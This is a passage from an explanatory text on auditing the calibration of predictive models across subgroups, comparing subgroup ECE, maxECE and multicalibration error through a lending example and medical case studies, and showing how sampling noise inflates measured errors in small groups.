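Suppose the lender has lost its records of who defaulted. It still has a file of 500 repaid loans and a file of all 1,000 applicants without outcomes, and it knows that half of all applicants repay. Futami and Ishida show that this is enough to estimate the cell residuals. Group B's applicants with a score of 0.3 account for 6 of the 500 repaid loans, or 1.2%. Since half of all applicants repay, this cell's repayers make up 0.5 × 0.012 = 0.006 of all applicants. The cell's scores add up to 15, and dividing by the 1,000 applicants gives 0.015. The residual is 0.006 − 0.015 = −0.009, as in the table.

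To get B's subgroup ECE, the lender should divide by B's share of all applicants, which it can read from the second file. In this example B also accounts for 10% of the repaid loans, so dividing by either share would give the same result. But a group that rarely repays has a smaller share of the repaid loans than of the applicants. If it made up 10% of applicants and 5% of repaid loans, dividing by its share of repaid loans would double its subgroup ECE.

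Futami and Ishida hid the labels for their experiments, so they could calculate each group's mass from the complete test set. They also give corrections for when no such set exists. For example, an auditor might have only cases with label 1, each with an estimate of how likely similar cases are to have that label. A case with an estimated probability of 0.25 then represents four cases in the population, because three out of four similar cases would be missing.

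### Why take the maximum?

An auditor could instead average the subgroup ECEs, but weighting them by mass would cancel the division that made group B's error visible. In the lending example, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036, so a severe error for one applicant in ten looks like a mild error for everyone. If group B were 1% of the population, its ECE of 0.18 would add less than 0.002 to the average.

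An unweighted average, which is 0.10 here, depends heavily on which subgroups the auditor lists. If the auditor also listed two halves of group A, each with an ECE of 0.02, the average would fall to 0.06, while maxECE would stay at 0.18. An average also counts some people more than others when subgroups overlap. In the California list, a Black woman who never married belongs to four subgroups, so an average would count errors in her score four times. Hansen and colleagues use the maximum to avoid the fairness concerns that arise when averaged groups differ in size or overlap.

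The maximum is also easy to interpret. If maxECE is 0.05, every subgroup that passed the cutoff has an ECE of at most 0.05. Guy and colleagues add that the subgroup with the maximum ECE has the most room for improvement, so developers can start there.

However, maxECE measures only the worst subgroup's error. It is 0.18 whether one of ten subgroups has an ECE of 0.18 and the others have 0.02, or all ten have 0.18. A developer could reduce the error in the other nine groups from 0.17 to 0.02 without changing maxECE. It would also stay the same if a correction repaired the worst group but made another group just as bad. Reporting the ECE and number of people for every subgroup would reveal these differences, and it takes no extra calculation because the auditor needs those values to find the maximum.

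### How does maxECE differ from a gap between groups?

Many fairness audits report the difference between groups instead of the worst value. In the lending example, the difference in ECE is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. Fairlearn suggests using the difference or ratio between the best and worst groups to summarize disparity, and the worst group's performance when the aim is to guarantee everyone a minimum quality of service. MaxECE follows the second approach.

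A small difference in ECE doesn't show that a model is well calibrated for either group. If both groups had an ECE of 0.18, the difference would be zero. A developer could also shrink the difference by making the scores for group A worse, which would help neither group. MaxECE would not improve in that case.

The difference in ECE can even be zero when the two groups are treated unequally, because ECE ignores the direction of errors. Suppose everyone has a score of 0.5, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay. Both groups have an ECE of 0.10, so the difference is zero, but people with the same score repay at rates 20 percentage points apart. MaxECE would be 0.10, which shows the miscalibration but not that the scores are too low for one group and too high for the other.

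An auditor can measure that kind of disparity by comparing the groups' outcome rates at the same score. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) do this for models that are calibrated overall. They weight each gap by the share of people with that score and by how evenly the two groups are mixed there, then add the results. In the lending example, B's repayment rate is 20 points below A's at a score of 0.3 and 20 points above it at 0.7. The weight is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 at both scores, so the weighted gaps are −0.009 and +0.009, which sum to zero.

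These weighted gaps equal group B's cell residuals, as they always do when a model is calibrated overall. In that case, Elzayn and Goldin's summary is the sum of a group's residuals with their signs kept. Subgroup ECE instead adds the absolute values and divides by the subgroup's mass. Keeping the signs shows whether a model favours one group on balance, but it lets opposite errors at different scores cancel. Elzayn and Goldin say this cancellation is a mathematical property of their measure, not a claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable. They note that a regulator who objects could use absolute values or a maximum instead.

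## What does witness-based multicalibration error measure?

ECE and maxECE add up a model's errors over score bins. Multicalibration error (MC) is more general. It applies a set of tests to the residuals and takes the largest result. The definition follows Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*:

MC = the largest value of |E[c(x) × w(f(x)) × (y − f(x))]| over all c in C and all w in W

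E is the average over the whole population, and C and W are two sets of functions that the auditor chooses.

The last factor, y − f(x), is the residual. The *subgroup function* c uses a case's features to determine its membership in a subgroup. It is usually 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, but it can also take values in between. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) uses fractions when membership is uncertain, so a person with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. The *score function* w depends only on the score and gives the residuals at each score a weight between −1 and 1.

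For example, take the lender whose under-25 applicants had a cell residual of −0.006 for scores between 0.6 and 0.7. Let c be 1 for applicants under 25 and w be 1 for scores in that range, and let both be 0 otherwise. The product is zero for everyone outside the cell, so the average equals the cell residual, −0.006.

If a model gave every case its true probability, the average would be zero for every choice of c and w, because the residuals of cases with the same features would cancel. If the average for a pair (c, w) is clearly different from zero, that is evidence that some scores are wrong. Researchers call such a pair a *witness* because anyone with the data can check this evidence by computing a single average. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) defines "auditing with a witness" as an audit that returns a function that reveals the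 miscalibration, whereas a simpler audit would return only a pass or a fail.

Adding functions to C or W can raise MC but never lower it, so an MC figure means little unless the auditor also states which witnesses were allowed. The same is true of maxECE and its list of subgroups.

### How the score functions change the metric

The set C determines which groups the audit covers, and the set W determines which patterns of error it can find within a group. Different choices of W give quite different metrics.

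The simplest choice is a single witness function, w = 1 at every score. The test then compares a group's average score with its outcome rate, and the requirement that the two be close in every group is called *multiaccuracy*. This test misses errors that cancel between high and low scores, so it gives zero for both groups in the lending example of the last section.

Adding the function w(s) = s, which weights each residual by the score, is enough to find the problem. Group A's residuals are +0.009 at a score of 0.3 and −0.009 at 0.7, so its weighted average is 0.3 × 0.009 − 0.7 × 0.009 = −0.0036. Group B's residuals have the opposite signs, so its weighted average is +0.0036. A's negative value means that its scores are too spread out, since its applicants repay at rates of 0.32 and 0.68, while B's positive value means that its scores are not spread out enough.

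Gopalan, Kim and colleagues call this second level *degree-2 multicalibration*, and they define higher degrees using higher powers of the score. They prove that if a model passes the degree-2 tests exactly, its scores vary no more within any group than the true probabilities do. This is not guaranteed for a multiaccurate model, which could give a score of 1 to people with a 70% chance of repaying and 0 to people with a 30% chance, and still be right on average.

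An auditor can examine particular scores using *single-bin indicators*, functions that equal 1 in one score bin and 0 in all others. If the functions c are subgroup indicators, each witness selects one cell, and MC is the largest |m(g,b)| in the table of cell residuals.

Witness-based multicalibration error differs from binned ECE, even when the whole population is the only group. With single-bin indicators, it is the largest absolute residual in any one bin, while ECE sums the absolute residuals over all bins. For the 1,000 cases in three bins with residuals of +0.025, −0.018 and −0.006, the first is 0.025 and the ECE is 0.049. Futami and Ishida write, when they introduce the definition, that single-bin indicators recover binned ECE, but the ECE formula in their experiments correctly sums over bins.

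To recover the sum, W has to contain functions that cover all the bins at once, with a weight of +1 or −1 in each. For the three bins, the function with weights +1, −1 and −1 gives

0.025 + 0.018 + 0.006 = 0.049

No other choice of signs gives a larger result, because the best sign for each bin is the sign of its own residual. The same argument works inside a subgroup, where the largest result is the sum over bins of |m(g,b)|, which equals the subgroup's mass times its ECE. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, use this equivalence in the other direction to rewrite a sum of absolute values as a maximum over sign patterns.

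Gopalan, Kim and colleagues allow only weights between 0 and 1. This can lower the measured error, because without negative weights the sizes of the positive and negative residuals can't be added together. For the three bins, the positive residuals total 0.025 and the negative ones total 0.024 in absolute value, so the best witness gives 0.025. In general, the error under this restriction is between half the ECE and the full ECE.

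If W contains every function with values between −1 and 1, a witness can have a separate sign at each distinct score, without bins. The error is then the unbinned ECE for the whole population, or the subgroup's mass times its unbinned ECE for a subgroup. It therefore has the same sudden jumps as unbinned ECE. For the earlier predictor with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, a witness with weight −1 at the lower score and +1 at the higher gives an error of 0.49.

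A *Lipschitz* condition prevents this by limiting how quickly w can change. Two scores that differ by 0.02 can have weights that differ by at most 0.02. Half the cases have a residual of −0.49 and half have +0.49, so the largest error a witness can now produce is 0.5 × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0049. This maximum, computed over the whole population, is called the *smooth calibration error*. It differs from smooth ECE, which is about 0.06 for the same predictor. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues prove that changing the scores by δ on average raises the error under Lipschitz witnesses by at most 3δ, and that this also holds within subgroups.

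Futami and Ishida also mention letting w be the indicator of any interval of scores instead of K fixed bins. With the whole population as the only group, this gives the *cutoff calibration error*. It avoids an arbitrary choice of bin boundaries, but errors of opposite sign within an interval still cancel.

### Why MC can't tell the two lending groups apart

The lending example shows how much the choice of W matters, and also what it leaves unchanged:

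| Score functions in W | Largest result for group A | Largest result for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The score itself | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| Lipschitz functions | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| Single bins | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| +1 or −1 in each bin | 0.018 | 0.018 |

All four cells have an absolute residual of 0.009, so MC with single-bin indicators is 0.009. The two groups tie in every row, even though B's scores are off by 18 percentage points and A's by 2.

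The tie arises because MC, unlike subgroup ECE, is not divided by subgroup mass, so it is in effect a count of people as a fraction of all applicants. In every cell, the expected number of repayments is off by nine, so MC is 9/1,000 = 0.009 whether the cell contains 450 applicants or 50.

A tie also makes it unstable which witness is the worst. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, point out that the witness in MC is chosen after seeing the data, so the worst witness in one batch need not be the worst in the next. In the lending example, one more or one fewer repayment would decide which of the four cells an audit reported. An auditor should check how close the other groups came before using MC to name the worst one.

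### Different errors with the same name

Researchers use the term "multicalibration error" for several quantities. They differ in how they combine a group's bins and in when they take the maximum:

| Version | Calculation | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cell | The largest absolute cell residual in any group and bin | 0.009 |
| Sum over bins | The sum of a group's absolute cell residuals, for the worst group | 0.018 |
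| Squared gaps | The average squared gap in a group, times the group's mass, for the worst group | 0.00324 |
| Swap | The largest absolute residual in each bin, added over bins | 0.018 |

Futami and Ishida report the largest cell in their experiments, and Gopalan, Kim and colleagues use the same form for what they call full multicalibration. Dai and colleagues use it for predictions made one after another, adding up residuals over time instead of averaging them.

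These versions all measure absolute error, which weights each cell's residual by the cell's share of the population. The original definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limits the gap inside each cell, so B's gap of 0.18 would count in full. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues say they chose absolute error to avoid working with averages inside small cells, and note that one can convert between the two by adjusting the tolerance.

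In most 2026 work on how much data multicalibration requires, the error is a sum over bins. For models that predict several related quantities together, such as the mean and variance of the length of a patient's hospital stay, Lu and colleagues define the error as the largest ECE-type sum in any group. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, also sums over the predicted values and attributes the same measure to Collina and colleagues.

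Even within this version, papers represent groups differently, which changes the measured error. Okoroafor uses a function that is +1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else, while Gopalan, Kim and colleagues use 1 and 0. In the lending example, the residuals of A and B have opposite signs at each score, so the +1/−1 function, which subtracts one group's residuals from the other's, doubles the error from 0.018 to 0.036.

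The number of samples an algorithm needs depends heavily on which version of the error it has to bound. The general algorithm of Gopalan, Kim and colleagues needs roughly 1/α⁴ samples to bring the largest witness result down to α. Okoroafor cites about 1/ε⁸ for the same algorithm when the aim is a sum of at most ε. The change of definition would account for this difference. With about 1/ε bins, keeping the sum below ε can require every cell to be below ε², and substituting ε² for α in 1/α⁴ gives 1/ε⁸. Okoroafor reports that about 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient for the sum when the list of groups is finite and the algorithm can go through it one group at a time.

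Squaring the gaps, as Roelofs and colleagues do for ECE, gives more weight to large errors. In the lending example, group A's value is 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.00036 and group B's is 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.00324, so the two groups get different values even though the squared version still weights them by mass. Each group's value is how much the model's mean squared error would fall if someone replaced the scores in each of the group's cells with the observed rate.

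The *swap* version lets the worst group differ from one score to the next, so it is never smaller than the sum over bins. Suppose the only nonzero residuals are +0.02 for women at a score of 0.3 and +0.02 for seniors at a score of 0.7. The largest cell is 0.02, and so is the sum over bins, because each group is miscalibrated at only one score. The swap error is 0.04, because it counts both the women at 0.3 and the seniors at 0.7.

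Okoroafor shows that the swap error, though stricter than the sum over bins, can be easier to compute. This matters when the groups are too numerous to list, such as all the groups that a small decision tree could define, and an auditor has to search for the worst group with a learning algorithm. For the swap error, the auditor can search at each score separately, once for scores that are too high and once for scores that are too low, so a model with ten distinct scores needs 20 searches. The sum over bins requires a single group that does badly across all the scores together, and the auditor doesn't know in advance at which scores that group's residuals will be positive. Trying every pattern of signs takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 searches for ten scores and over a million for twenty.

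Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can avoid this problem in general, even if an approximate answer is enough. For some collections of groups, it is easier to train a multicalibrated model than to measure the multicalibration error of a model someone else trained. This matters to a regulator who wants to check every group a computer could define, but it doesn't affect an audit of 10 or 20 listed subgroups, which only requires filling in a table of cell residuals.

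### From a witness to a correction

A witness shows where the scores are wrong and also how to correct them. If the average c(x) × w(f(x)) × (y − f(x)) is positive, raising scores where c × w is positive and lowering them where it is negative will reduce the error. Post-processing algorithms use this directly. Futami and Ishida apply the following update:

new f(x) = f(x) + λ × τ × c(x) × w(f(x)), limited to the range from 0 to 1

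Here λ is a small step size and τ is +1 or −1, the sign of the witness's average. The algorithm finds a witness whose result is too large, applies the update, and recomputes the residuals. It repeats these steps until no such witness remains.

It isn't obvious that this process ever ends. Groups overlap, so raising the scores of women might fix one cell and spoil another that contains older women. The proof that it stops follows the squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities, averaged over the population. Call the witness's average R, with its sign chosen so that R is positive. Expanding the square shows that an update reduces this distance by at least

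2λR − λ²

The first term is the gain from moving scores in the right direction. The second is the largest possible loss from moving some scores too far. Limiting the scores to the range from 0 to 1 never moves them further from the true probabilities, which lie in that range.

Futami and Ishida set λ to ε/2, where ε is the largest MC they are willing to accept. They update only when a witness exceeds 3ε/4 in the sample. If there is enough data for every estimate to be within ε/4 of its true value, then R is above ε/2, and each update reduces the squared distance by at least

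2 × (ε/2) × (ε/2) − (ε/2)² = ε²/4

The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 4/ε² updates. One correction may still undo part of another, but the algorithm can't return to an earlier set of predictions, because every update lowers the squared distance. When the algorithm stops, every witness is at most 3ε/4 in the sample, and so at most ε in the population.

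In the lending example, suppose the lender wants an MC of at most 0.01 and has enough data to treat the residuals as exact. The step size is 0.005, and the algorithm corrects any cell with a residual above 0.0075. Each of A's two cells needs one update, which reduces its gap from 0.02 to 0.015. Each of B's needs six, which reduce its gap from 0.18 to 0.15. The algorithm stops after 14 updates, far below the worst-case limit of 40,000. The model now meets the target, but B's subgroup ECE is still 0.15 because the metric allows larger gaps in small groups.

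Each update also reduces the model's squared error against the actual labels. It falls by the same amount as the squared distance to the true probabilities, because the two differ only by a constant that no model can remove. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues emphasise that post-processing for multicalibration therefore need not make predictions less accurate, which they consider an advantage over many other fairness criteria. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum require that recalibration not increase the squared error. This rules out the trivial solution of giving every case the average outcome rate, which calibrates a model overall but usually makes its predictions much worse.

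The algorithm can use any witness that is bad enough, even if it isn't the worst one. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that the process takes more rounds when the auditor returns weaker witnesses, but the final guarantee stays the same. The algorithm can therefore handle collections of groups that are too large to search one by one. For each score function w, the algorithm of Gopalan, Kim and colleagues labels every case with w(f(x)) × (y − f(x)) and trains an ordinary learning algorithm to predict these labels from the features. If the learner finds a function c that predicts them even slightly, then (c, w) is a witness. The model passes if the learner finds no such function for any w.

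These guarantees require enough data, and the gains on real data are less reliable. Futami and Ishida ran the procedure with full labels on four tabular datasets, with six types of model and ten random seeds, for a total of 240 runs. It did not always reduce MC on held-out test data, partly because many of the models already had little multicalibration error. On their image and text models, Platt scaling, which adjusts all scores with one simple curve and ignores groups, was often a strong alternative, especially for reducing ECE.

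## How much of a small subgroup's measured error is sampling noise?

A perfectly calibrated model almost never has a measured ECE of zero. Suppose a model gives ten applicants a score of 0.5, and each has a 50% chance of repaying. Exactly five will repay in only about a quarter of such samples. In the rest, the observed rate is above or below 0.5, and ECE counts both as error because it takes absolute values. Across all such samples, the measured gap averages about 12 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

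This *finite-sample bias* is largest in small groups, so a model can look much worse calibrated for a subgroup of 50 people than for the rest of the population even when it is equally well calibrated for both.

### How large is the bias?

The bias depends on how much an observed rate varies by chance. If each of the n_b people in a bin has a probability p of having label 1, the standard deviation of the observed rate is

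σ_b = √(p(1−p)/n_b)

For a calibrated model, the gap between the observed rate and the mean score varies around zero by this amount, roughly in the shape of a bell curve. The average distance from the centre of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of cases, so for a perfectly calibrated model

expected ECE ≈ the sum over bins of (n_b/n) × √(2/π) × √(p(1−p)/n_b)

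With ten equally filled bins and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected ECE from sampling noise alone is almost exactly 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the group. That is 0.14 for 50 people and 0.014 for 5,000. It also grows with the square root of the number of bins, because more bins means fewer people in each.

In the lending example, everyone has a score of 0.3 or 0.7, so p(1−p) is 0.21 in every cell:

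| Group | People at each score | Expected ECE if calibrated | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| B | 50 | 0.052 | 0.18 |

Group A's error is barely higher than what chance alone would produce on average. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error at least this large in about one sample in three. Group B's error is more than three times what chance alone would produce on average, and a perfectly calibrated model would have an error that large in fewer than one sample in 1,000. The lender therefore has strong evidence that the scores are miscalibrated for group B, but almost none for group A.

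It would be a mistake to subtract 0.052 from group B's error, because the bias shrinks as the true gap grows. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, describe the bias as "folding". If chance could put the measured gap on either side of zero, taking the absolute value folds the negative side onto the positive side and raises the average. If the true gap is large compared with the noise, nearly every sample gives a gap with the same sign, so there is little to fold. For a true gap of size e, the average measured gap is

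σ × √(2/π) × exp(−e²/(2σ²)) + e × (2Φ(e/σ) − 1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When e is zero, only the *noise floor*, σ × √(2/π), remains. In their illustration, a true gap of 0.010 shows up as 0.025 on average, while a true gap of 0.045 shows up as 0.047. If the true gap were 0.18 in both of group B's cells, the bias would be less than 0.001.

The best-calibrated models therefore have the most exaggerated measured errors. Roelofs and colleagues found this pattern in simulations based on image classifiers. They also estimated how much data an evaluator needs to tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one at a 5% false-positive rate. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, an evaluator could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

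These calculations assume that cases are independent, but hospital records and web data often include several cases from the same person. Suppose 50 patients contribute four scans each, and a patient's four scans always have the same score and the same label. The 200 scans are then no more informative than 50 independent scans, so the expected ECE of a calibrated model is 0.14 instead of 0.07.

In *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) developed a test of whether two groups have the same outcome rate at the same score. The test treats people, rather than records, as independent. They show that assuming independent records instead can change the result substantially.

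### Why does the smallest group tend to come out worst?

MaxECE has a second source of bias, because it is the largest of several noisy numbers. If a calibrated model scores ten separate groups of 50 people, each group's measured ECE averages about 0.14, but the largest of the ten averages about 0.20. With twenty groups, the largest averages about 0.21. The effect is weaker when groups overlap, because they share some of the same chance errors.

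When groups differ in size, dividing by subgroup mass makes the smallest group likely to have the largest measured error. If nine groups have 5,000 people each and a tenth group has 50, a calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.014 in each large group and 0.14 in the small one. The small group would have the largest ECE in nearly every sample. Developers who start with the group with the largest ECE would start with this one, whether or not its scores need fixing.

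This problem affects the benchmark datasets in the last few sections. On the credit card default data, Futami and Ishida report that a logistic regression model had an ECE of 0.012 and a maxECE of 0.115. If the roughly 45 married clients over 60 in the test set were spread evenly over five bins and about a fifth of them defaulted, a perfectly calibrated model would still have a measured ECE of about 0.11 on average for this subgroup. The maxECE of 0.115 is therefore weak evidence that the model is miscalibrated for any group, though it may still be.

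Multicalibration error has the opposite tendency. It in effect counts unexpected outcomes, and chance changes that count more in large cells. In the lending example, chance alone typically shifts the number of repayments by about 10 in each of group A's cells and about 3 in each of group B's. All four cells are off by nine, which is ordinary for A but nearly three standard deviations for B. The groups therefore tie in MC even though the evidence of miscalibration is much stronger for B. Guy and colleagues account for this by weighting each group's error by its signal-to-noise ratio.

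### How much data does each metric need?

MC is easier to estimate than maxECE because every witness is an average over the whole sample. For finite lists of groups and score functions, Futami and Ishida show that the estimate differs from the true MC by an amount on the order of

√(log(2 × number of groups × number of score functions) / n)

They state this rate for data with incomplete labels, and the standard argument gives the same rate for complete labels. Because of the logarithm, the expression grows slowly as tests are added, by 37% from 100 cells to 10,000. To check the rate, they ran a simulation with eight subgroups, ten bins and samples of 128 to 65,536 cases, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as predicted.

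The precision of a subgroup's measured ECE depends on the number of people sampled from that subgroup, μ_g × n. If a group makes up 1% of the population, measuring its ECE as precisely as the overall ECE takes a total sample about 100 times as large. MC avoids this requirement only because it weights each gap by the cell's share of the population, which makes it less demanding for small groups. If the true gap is 0.18 in a cell that holds 0.1% of the population, the residual is 0.18 × 0.001 = 0.00018, and an auditor can estimate it to within 0.001 without learning anything useful about the people in that cell.

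If developers also use the same data to choose between models, the model with the lowest measured error may have come out lowest by chance. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) gives bounds on how much data is enough to keep measured and true errors close for every predictor in a class at once. These errors are conditional on the group and the score, like the gap inside a cell. This makes the problem harder than the usual ones in learning theory, because changing the predictor also changes which people are in each cell.

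According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, these bounds depend only on the logarithm of the number of predictors when the class is finite. They guarantee that the measurements are reliable, but every predictor in the class could still have a large error. Producing a predictor with a small error is a separate problem, which takes about 1/ε³ samples, the rate given in the last section.

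### Skin lesions and heart attacks

In *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) found an apparent racial disparity that sample size could explain. They trained models to detect malignant skin lesions using a Brazilian database of 2,298 photographs. Skin tone was available for 1,494 of these, with about 20 light-skinned cases for every dark-skinned one, which implies about 70 photographs of dark skin in total and far fewer in any one test set.

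Over 25 runs with different splits of the data, the models separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. But ECE and several other calibration measures were significantly worse for dark-skinned patients. These differences disappeared when the researchers used random subsets of the light-skinned cases, each the same size as the dark-skinned group.

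The low power of a comparison between two small groups could explain this on its own, but two further checks suggest that bias played a large part. First, most of the measures changed significantly when the researchers compared the full light-skinned test set with a smaller sample of the same people, even though there was no racial difference between the two. Second, in a simulation of a million cases with known probabilities, a perfectly calibrated model had a significantly higher ECE on a tenth of the test set than on all of it. The effect became less noticeable as the researchers made the model less calibrated.

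The study shows that the original difference in ECE was not good evidence of a disparity. It does not show that the models were equally well calibrated for both groups, because there were too few photographs of dark skin to establish that. Ricci Lara and colleagues add that the problem is likely to be worse for recalibrated models, because their true errors are small compared with the noise.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured the effect of sample size on data from 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They used the integrated calibration index, a medical counterpart of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth curve. They fitted one model on 8,830 patients and another on only 500, then tested both on samples of different sizes from the remaining 32,000 patients. They repeated this 100 times, with these average results:

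| Patients in the test sample | Model fitted on 8,830 | Model fitted on 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0194 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0170 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0164 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0159 |

The first model's measured error was three times as high with 500 patients as with 32,000, although the model and the population were the same. With 500 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of about 0.0120, so nearly all of the first model's 0.0130 could be noise. If a hospital had 500 patients from one ethnic group and 32,000 from another, this effect alone could make the model's error look three times as high for the smaller group.

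The second model was miscalibrated, and its measured error changed much less with sample size. Its error was 1.5 times the first model's with 500 test patients and 3.6 times with 32,000. Noise in small samples can therefore make a good model look bad and hide how much better one model is than another.

### Estimates above the possible maximum

Futami and Ishida's experiments with incomplete labels show what happens to the three metrics when noise increases but the model stays the same. For each model, they calculated the errors once with the true labels and once with incomplete ones. These are averages over ten runs on the income dataset, with the value from the true labels first:

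| Model | Incomplete labels | ECE | maxECE | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Some positives, plus unlabelled cases | 0.025 → 0.027 | 0.074 → 0.153 | 0.0037 → 0.0041 |
| Logistic regression | Positives with confidences | 0.227 → 0.274 | 0.352 → 2.350 | 0.043 → 0.062 |
| Random forest | Positives with confidences | 0.010 → 0.003 | 0.054 → 0.017 | 0.0016 → 0.0006 |

For the decision tree, ECE and MC barely changed but maxECE doubled, probably because of extra noise in the small groups. For the lender that lost its default records, the number of positives comes from one sample and the scores from another. A small group may by chance be slightly overrepresented in one of them, and dividing by the group's small mass magnifies the difference.

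The logistic regression model's estimated maxECE of 2.35 cannot be the true value, because the gap between a score and an outcome rate cannot exceed 1. All the averages above 1 come from models that Futami and Ishida trained and audited using only cases with label 1, each with an estimated probability, or confidence, r.

In this setting, a case with score f(x) and confidence r contributes 1 − f(x)/r to the estimated residual, so a very small r can make the contribution very large. Suppose 40% of the population has label 1 and the auditor has a sample of 1,000 such cases. One of them has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.001, the floor in Futami and Ishida's settings. It contributes 1 − 500 = −499, which shifts the cell residual by 0.4 × 499/1,000, or about 0.2. If the group's mass is 0.05, this one case could change the group's estimated ECE by about 0.2/0.05 = 4.

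The confidences in these experiments came from a separate model. Futami and Ishida say that errors in them probably explain why some MC estimates in this setting were inaccurate. The same errors could also have produced the values above 1, although this is an inference from the formula and not one of their findings. This would happen if the separate model gave very low confidences to some cases with label 1 in small groups. The results also varied widely. The estimate of 2.35 had a standard deviation of 0.84 across the ten runs.

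The random forest's estimated errors are too low. The confidences also came from a random forest, so f(x) and r were probably almost equal in most cases. The contribution 1 − f(x)/r is then close to zero even if both are wrong. An auditor who takes confidences from a model similar to the one under test may therefore find no miscalibration, however much there is.

### What can an auditor do about the noise?

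An auditor can simulate what the audit would find if the model were perfectly calibrated. The auditor keeps everyone's score and group memberships but replaces each label with a random draw that is 1 with probability f(x). Recalculating maxECE with many sets of random labels shows how large it tends to be by chance. In the lending example, it would exceed about 0.10 in 5% of simulations, so the measured value of 0.18 is hard to attribute to noise. The simulation automatically accounts for unequal bins, overlapping groups and the bias from taking a maximum.

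However, this approach only tests whether the model is perfectly calibrated, which no real model is. It can reject a model over a gap too small to matter if the group is very large, and it can miss a serious error in a small group. It also requires a more complicated simulation if the data includes several records from the same person.

Matched subsampling, as in the skin lesion study, is simpler and makes comparisons between groups fairer. But it equalizes the bias without removing it, so both groups' measured errors are still too high. It also discards most of the larger group's data, about 19 of every 20 light-skinned cases in that study. The result depends on which cases remain, so the auditor should average over many random subsets.

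Another option is to estimate the bias and subtract it. This is easiest with squared gaps, because noise increases the average squared gap by exactly σ², whatever the true gap is. Roelofs and colleagues trace one such debiased estimator to 2012 work on forecasting. In the lending example, it gives zero for group A, because the squared gap of 0.0004 is smaller than the estimated σ² of about 0.0005. For group B it gives about 0.17. When the model was perfectly calibrated in their simulations, this estimator was more accurate than their own method, which chooses the number of bins, but it was less accurate for models with realistic errors.

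Absolute gaps are harder to correct because the bias depends on the true gap, which the auditor doesn't know. Sadatsafavi and colleagues compare two solutions. The *plug-in* method treats the measured gap as the true gap, calculates the bias from the folding formula and subtracts it. The *inversion* method solves for the true gap that would produce the measured gap on average. In the lending example, the plug-in method reduces group A's error from 0.02 to about 0.016, and inversion reduces it to about 0.012. Both leave group B's error at about 0.18.

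The plug-in method tends to correct too little when the true gap is small, because the bias is greatest at a true gap of zero and the measured gap is usually further from zero than the true one. Inversion can either correct each point on the calibration curve separately or shrink the whole curve by one factor, which is called *global* inversion. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, global inversion reduced the average measured error from 0.0245 to 0.0083.

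The benefits were smaller for miscalibrated models. Global inversion reduced the average bias from 0.0087 to 0.0024, but the typical distance between the estimate and the truth only fell from 0.0127 to 0.0124. With one of the three smoothing methods tested, that distance increased by 10%. On the heart attack data, global inversion reduced the well-fitted model's error with 500 test patients from 0.0130 to 0.0067, still above the 0.0039 it gave with 32,000. It lowered the other model's error to 0.0144, below that model's large-sample value of 0.0158. These corrections are therefore most useful when the measured error is close to the noise floor.

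Ricci Lara and colleagues found that a different kind of measure was less sensitive to sample size. They fitted a Platt scaling curve on separate validation data and measured how much it improved the model's squared error or log loss on the test set. But this measure needs extra labelled data and detects only errors that such a simple curve can fix. In the lending example, a single curve fitted to all applicants would reveal no error, because the two groups' errors cancel.

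Evaluators often report uncertainty with a *bootstrap* interval. They draw many new samples from the data with replacement, recalculate the error for each, and report the range that contains, say, 95% of the results. For ECE, each new sample has its own folding bias, so the interval is too high and almost never includes zero, even if the model is calibrated. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying a bias correction to each new sample, which makes an error of exactly zero possible. They have not yet tested how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

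Using fewer bins also reduces the noise. For a calibrated model with evenly spread scores and a group of 50 people, going from ten bins to two lowers the expected ECE from 0.14 to about 0.07. But with fewer bins, more errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. The auditor should use the same bins for large and small groups, or the groups' measured errors will also differ because of the binning.

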